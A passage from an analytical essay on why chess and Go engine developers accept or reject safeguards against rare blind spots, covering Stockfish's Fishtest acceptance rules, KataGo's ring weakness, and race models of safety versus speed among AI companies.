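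Both are sequential probability ratio tests, which have no fixed number of games. The tester chooses a low and a high value for the patch's effect on strength. As results come in, Fishtest computes how much more likely they are under the high value than under the low one, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. The patch passes if the logarithm reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), which gives a patch whose true effect equals the low value about a 5% chance of passing.

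The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's test bounds as 0 and 2 for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. These are in normalized Elo, so one point is not exactly one ordinary Elo point. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that using this unit makes the expected length of a test independent of how many games end in draws.

Contributors can use a looser pair of tests, with values of −1.75 and 0.25, for patches that simplify the code. They can also use these tests for bug fixes and other special cases, but only if they discuss the patch and get approval first. According to the rules, approval is required because contributors might otherwise come to prefer the looser tests.

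If the logarithm behaves like a random walk, a patch with a true effect of x passes one of these tests with probability

1 / (1 + 19^(m − x))

where m is the midpoint of the two values. The next table gives the chance of passing both the short and the long test, assuming that the patch has the same effect in both.

| True effect (normalized Elo) | Standard tests | Looser tests |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 77% | over 99% |
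| +1 | 9% | 99% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
| −0.5 | 0.003% | 46% |
| −1 | almost zero | 10% |
| −2 | almost zero | 0.06% |

A safeguard that weakens Stockfish by two Elo points has practically no chance of being adopted by either route. Wang and colleagues' ban on early passing, which lowered KataGo's strength by about 29 Elo points, would fail almost at once under rules like these.

A slower search has to pass the same tests. According to the Stockfish project, a patch that only makes the engine 1% faster passes with a probability of about 85%. Even a speed difference this small therefore matters, and a cautious search that needs an extra calculation at every position would have to make up for the lost time.

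A contributor also can't offset the loss by adding an improvement to the same patch. The rules forbid tests that bundle several ideas, except for pairs of trivial changes that each narrowly failed. So a cautious rule that loses three points can't go in with a better search that gains five, even though the combined program would be stronger and safer.

Stockfish's developers test each patch against the engine's own previous version, not against rival engines. Even if Stockfish were 100 rating points ahead of every other program, a patch that lost two points would still fail. Rivalry may explain why the developers care so much about strength, but the tests would reject caution that weakens play even without rivals.

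### What a rare weakness is worth in test games

Suppose a safeguard fixes a failure that occurs in one ordinary game in 1,000, turning each of those losses into a win. The program's expected score rises by 0.001, or about 0.7 Elo. Under the usual approximation, confirming a gain this small would take about two million games. If the safeguard also loses one Elo point in other positions, the program is weaker in the test.

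KataGo's ring weakness is about this rare. In a comment on LessWrong, David Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. A fix would gain less than 0.7 Elo, because an ordinary opponent with a similar network would also rate the ring as safe and might never attack it.

Wu thinks the same rarity explains why KataGo's network never learned to judge rings during training. He suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from each stone to the next. This works if the group branches like a tree, but on a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A correct method would use more of the network's capacity, and because rings appear in so few games, training does little to favor it. He was over 70% confident in this general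 explanation.

After Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, the network's predictions for many of them changed greatly within two months. A small change in the mix of training games was enough for the network to learn the correct method, at least in part.

Engine developers could do the same with their acceptance tests. Fishtest lets them start games from a custom set of openings. Suppose one test game in 50 began from a position that the current version misjudges, and a safeguard gained an average of half a point in each of those games. The expected score per game would rise by 0.01, or about 7 Elo, enough to offset a loss of a few Elo in the other games. Choosing the positions is difficult because developers can only test for weaknesses that somebody has already found.

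Engine tournaments would normally give developers little extra reason to adopt a safeguard, because the other entrants are trying to beat the whole field. But an entrant could prepare an attack on one rival and play normally against the rest. In a tournament where ten equal programs all play each other, each program plays a ninth of its games against each rival. If the targeted program lost all of those games instead of half, its average score would fall from 50% to 44.4%, a drop of about 39 Elo. A defence that worked would then be worth adopting even if it lowered the program's rating by ten Elo.

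### Safeguards that engines have adopted

Some safeguards against rare failures do get into Stockfish. One concerns fortresses, positions in which the player with fewer or weaker pieces has a defence the opponent can't break. An engine may evaluate such a position as winning and move its pieces back and forth without making progress.

Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a patch to Stockfish, which at the time had a fast evaluator based on hand-written rules and a slower neural network called NNUE. In positions with unequal material, the patch made the engine use the network more as the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move grew. A long run without either suggests that the fast evaluator has found no way forward, so the engine spends extra time only in suspicious positions. The patch passed both strength tests. In the long one, it won 1,747 games and lost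 1,590, with 26,431 draws.

A patch from January 2021 dealt with blocked positions in another way. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210130-1220* (2021) records that it gave the attacking side a small bonus for keeping pawns on the board and gradually lowered the evaluation as moves passed without a capture or pawn move. The falling evaluation makes the search look sooner at pawn moves that could open the position. In the long test, which took 199,768 games, about 93% of them draws, the patched version won 504 more games than it lost. That is a gain of about 0.9 Elo, probably a slight overestimate because a sequential test stops when the results look good enough.

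Developers adopted both safeguards because engines won more games with them. The lower confidence bound (LCB) was added to Go engines for the same reason. None of these cases shows that developers would accept a safeguard that makes an engine weaker.

A patch from August 2026 comes closer, because it was meant to change how Stockfish looks for forced checkmates, not to win more games. Like most chess engines, Stockfish saves time by pruning, or skipping moves that look too weak to matter, which can make it miss a surprising mate. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026), the patch made some of the pruning depend on a new variable called seekMate. Judging by its name, the variable relaxes the pruning when the engine is searching for a mate. The engine still found all 61 mates in a set of short problems, but examined an average of about 13,000 positions per problem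 instead of 264,000.

This patch simplified an earlier one, and the developers accepted it under the looser tests meant for simplifications, after 41,504 short games and 111,234 long ones. On harder mates, the patched engine solved 3,700 of 6,554 problems in one collection, up from 3,202, but only 128 of 280 in an older set, down from 165.

Users who want a more careful engine can also modify Stockfish themselves. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Crystal* describes a version, meant to solve chess problems better, that adds fortress detection and corrects some rare blind spots caused by overly aggressive pruning. The page gives no figure for any loss of playing strength, but Crystal shows that cautious search can stay in use outside the strongest version, among users with other priorities.

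KataGo took a different path from Stockfish. Wu began adding ring positions to its training the same month that, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers disclosed the attack. He did so even though the fix could bring almost no benefit in ordinary games. It probably didn't reduce KataGo's strength much either.

Tseng and colleagues accepted a larger loss of playing strength with v9 because they were studying robustness, whereas Wu maintains an engine that people use for playing and analysis. These choices suggest that a developer will accept a small loss for protection against a publicly known attack, but they are only two cases, and neither involved a cautious search.

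### A model of developers in a race

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems may face a similar choice between safety and speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to finish wins everything. The model is about developing and releasing a dangerous technology, not tree search, but it specifies when competition leads teams to give up caution.

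Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, so a given level of safety slows every team equally. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's system works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad as a disaster.

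Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Setting the two equal gives the equilibrium,

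s = µ / (e·n)

or full safety if this is 1 or more.

When two firms both have µ and e equal to 1 and choose full safety, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If the first firm lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and averages 0.536, while the careful firm's average drops to 0.405. This gives the careful firm a reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both firms' safety is 0.5. Each then wins half the time, but half of the winning systems cause a disaster, so both firms average 0.25.

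A firm that returned to full safety while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only 12.5% of the time and average 0.125. Each firm therefore does worse by being safe alone, although both would be better off if both were safe.

### When safety survives the race

In the same example, teams maintain safety if µ is at least e·n, because capability then matters so much that skimping on safety brings little advantage. Lower enmity and fewer teams also help. With five teams instead of two, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

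If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To draw level with a leader at safety level s, the second team has to lower its safety to s − Δ. Its payoff would be s − Δ if it won this way and s·(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 if e is 1 and 0.6 if e is 0.5. If the lead is at least e, the leader can be fully safe.

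The table gives the probability of a disaster with two firms, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| µ | e | No capabilities known | Each firm knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safest when no firm knows how capable any firm is, including itself. A firm that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. When capability matters a lot, the race is less safe if firms know each other's capability than if each knows only its own, because two firms are close in capability more often than they are both weak.

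The model is pessimistic because it assumes that the race happens once, that only the winner gets anything from its own system, and that every bit of safety slows a team down. But engine developers compete repeatedly, weaker programs still have users, and some forms of caution make a program stronger. A Go program that loses to an adversary also doesn't destroy the value of its competitors' programs.

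The model's point about leads partly carries over. The leading engine can give up some strength and remain the leader. Tseng and colleagues call KataGo the strongest open-source Go program, so Wu may have had room for a small loss of strength. Stockfish's lead gives its contributors no such room, because its tests don't take the lead into account.

### Liability, reputation and regulation

Companies in many industries benefit from speed without abandoning safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the pharmaceutical industry as an example. They think the most plausible reason is that drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures. Customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines or keep products off the market. All three authors were at OpenAI, one of the companies in the AI development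 race that the paper describes.

Adding a penalty to the two-firm example shows how this works. Suppose a firm that causes a disaster loses L, measured against a gain of 1 for success. Winning is now worth s − (1 − s)·L to it. With e at 1, the same reasoning as before gives

s = µ/n + L / (1 + L)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1 and two firms, a penalty of 0.25 raises the equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.7. A penalty of 1, equal to the prize, makes both firms fully safe. But if µ is only 0.2, so that cutting safety does much more to decide the race, the penalty has to be nine times the prize.

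A company may not be able to pay that much. Askell and colleagues point out that if a company can't lose more than it owns, it may give too little weight to catastrophes. They give other reasons the usual incentives may be weak for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex system is, and the developers themselves may not know. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product. National rules may lead companies to move abroad, and AI could advance faster than courts and regulators can respond.

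Microsoft's position on facial recognition illustrates the problem of harm to others. The company argued that the technology could invade people's privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation requiring companies to reduce such risks. Askell and colleagues note that without liability or regulation, a company might not recoup what it spends on safeguards, even if it would prefer to have them.

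They also ask when firms would cooperate without being forced to. Each firm compares its expected result from being careful with its expected result from cutting safety, given the probability p that its rival will be careful. Suppose the two firms in the example can choose only a safety level of 1 or 0.5.

| | Rival at 1 | Rival at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm at 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Firm at 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.250 |

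A firm does better by being careful if the chance that its rival will also be careful is more than two thirds. Anything that reduces the loss to a careful firm whose rival breaks the agreement makes cooperation easier. For example, if a government contract for safe products raised that firm's payoff from 0.125 to 0.20, the chance would only need to be more than 44%. Companies can also build trust by letting others see what they are doing.

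Allowing firms only two levels of safety makes cooperation look easier than it would be, because a firm that can lower its safety slightly, to 0.9, gains even when its rival is fully careful. Removing that temptation would take a penalty or the expectation that a firm that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation in later rounds.

Industries have tried such agreements with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions. Voluntary promises without such backing are easier to abandon when they become expensive.

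OpenAI made one such promise in 2018. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building highly capable general AI first. In the model, a firm that joins its rival no longer has a reason to cut safety, but the promise works only if the rival believes it and the firm keeps it even when under pressure.

Few of these incentives apply to the developer of a Go engine. Developers aren't sued over lost games, no regulator checks for exploitable positions, and whoever is running the program usually bears the losses to an adversary. The remaining incentives are reputation and the developer's wish to fix a known fault, and both depend on somebody finding the fault and making it public, as Wang and colleagues did.

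### What a developer has to weigh

The size of the loss matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose caution lowers a program's score by a per game against ordinary opponents and raises it by b per game against adversaries. It improves the average only if the share of games against adversaries is more than

a / (a + b)

For the defended network v9, this share was about 28%. If a cautious search gave the same protection but lost only 10 Elo, the share would fall to 3.7%, and if it lost only 1 Elo, to 0.4%. A bot on a public server might well meet that many players who have learned a famous attack, but an engine that plays only in development tests and tournaments probably wouldn't.

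The developer who decides whether an engine uses cautious search may not be the person harmed by its blind spots. The developer sees cautious search lose two points in every test, while a user may discover a blind spot only when it ruins an important game or analysis. A company running a bot for prize money would have a direct reason to accept that loss in exchange for protection, and it could add its own cautious search to an open-source engine. The engine's developer could also offer caution as an option that is off by default. The default program would then lose no strength in tests, although Stockfish's maintainers might still reject the option if it made the code too complex.

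An engine that turned on caution automatically would avoid even that choice, if it had a reliable sign of danger. Stockfish's fortress patch used the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which takes almost no computation to count. A Go program can check exactly whether a group of connected stones forms a large ring, without relying on its network's estimate of its own error. Only in those positions would it then need to search further or apply a penalty.

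Suppose such a check triggered in 1% of ordinary games and lowered the expected score by 0.02 in each. The average loss would be 0.0002 per game, or about 0.14 Elo. Under Stockfish's looser tests, a change that lost 0.14 normalized points would pass both stages about 74% of the time. But a check for rings wouldn't detect the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones, and each new kind of attack might need its own check. A general penalty on uncertain moves could cover more attacks, but it would act in many more ordinary positions, where it loses the Elo that the tests measure.
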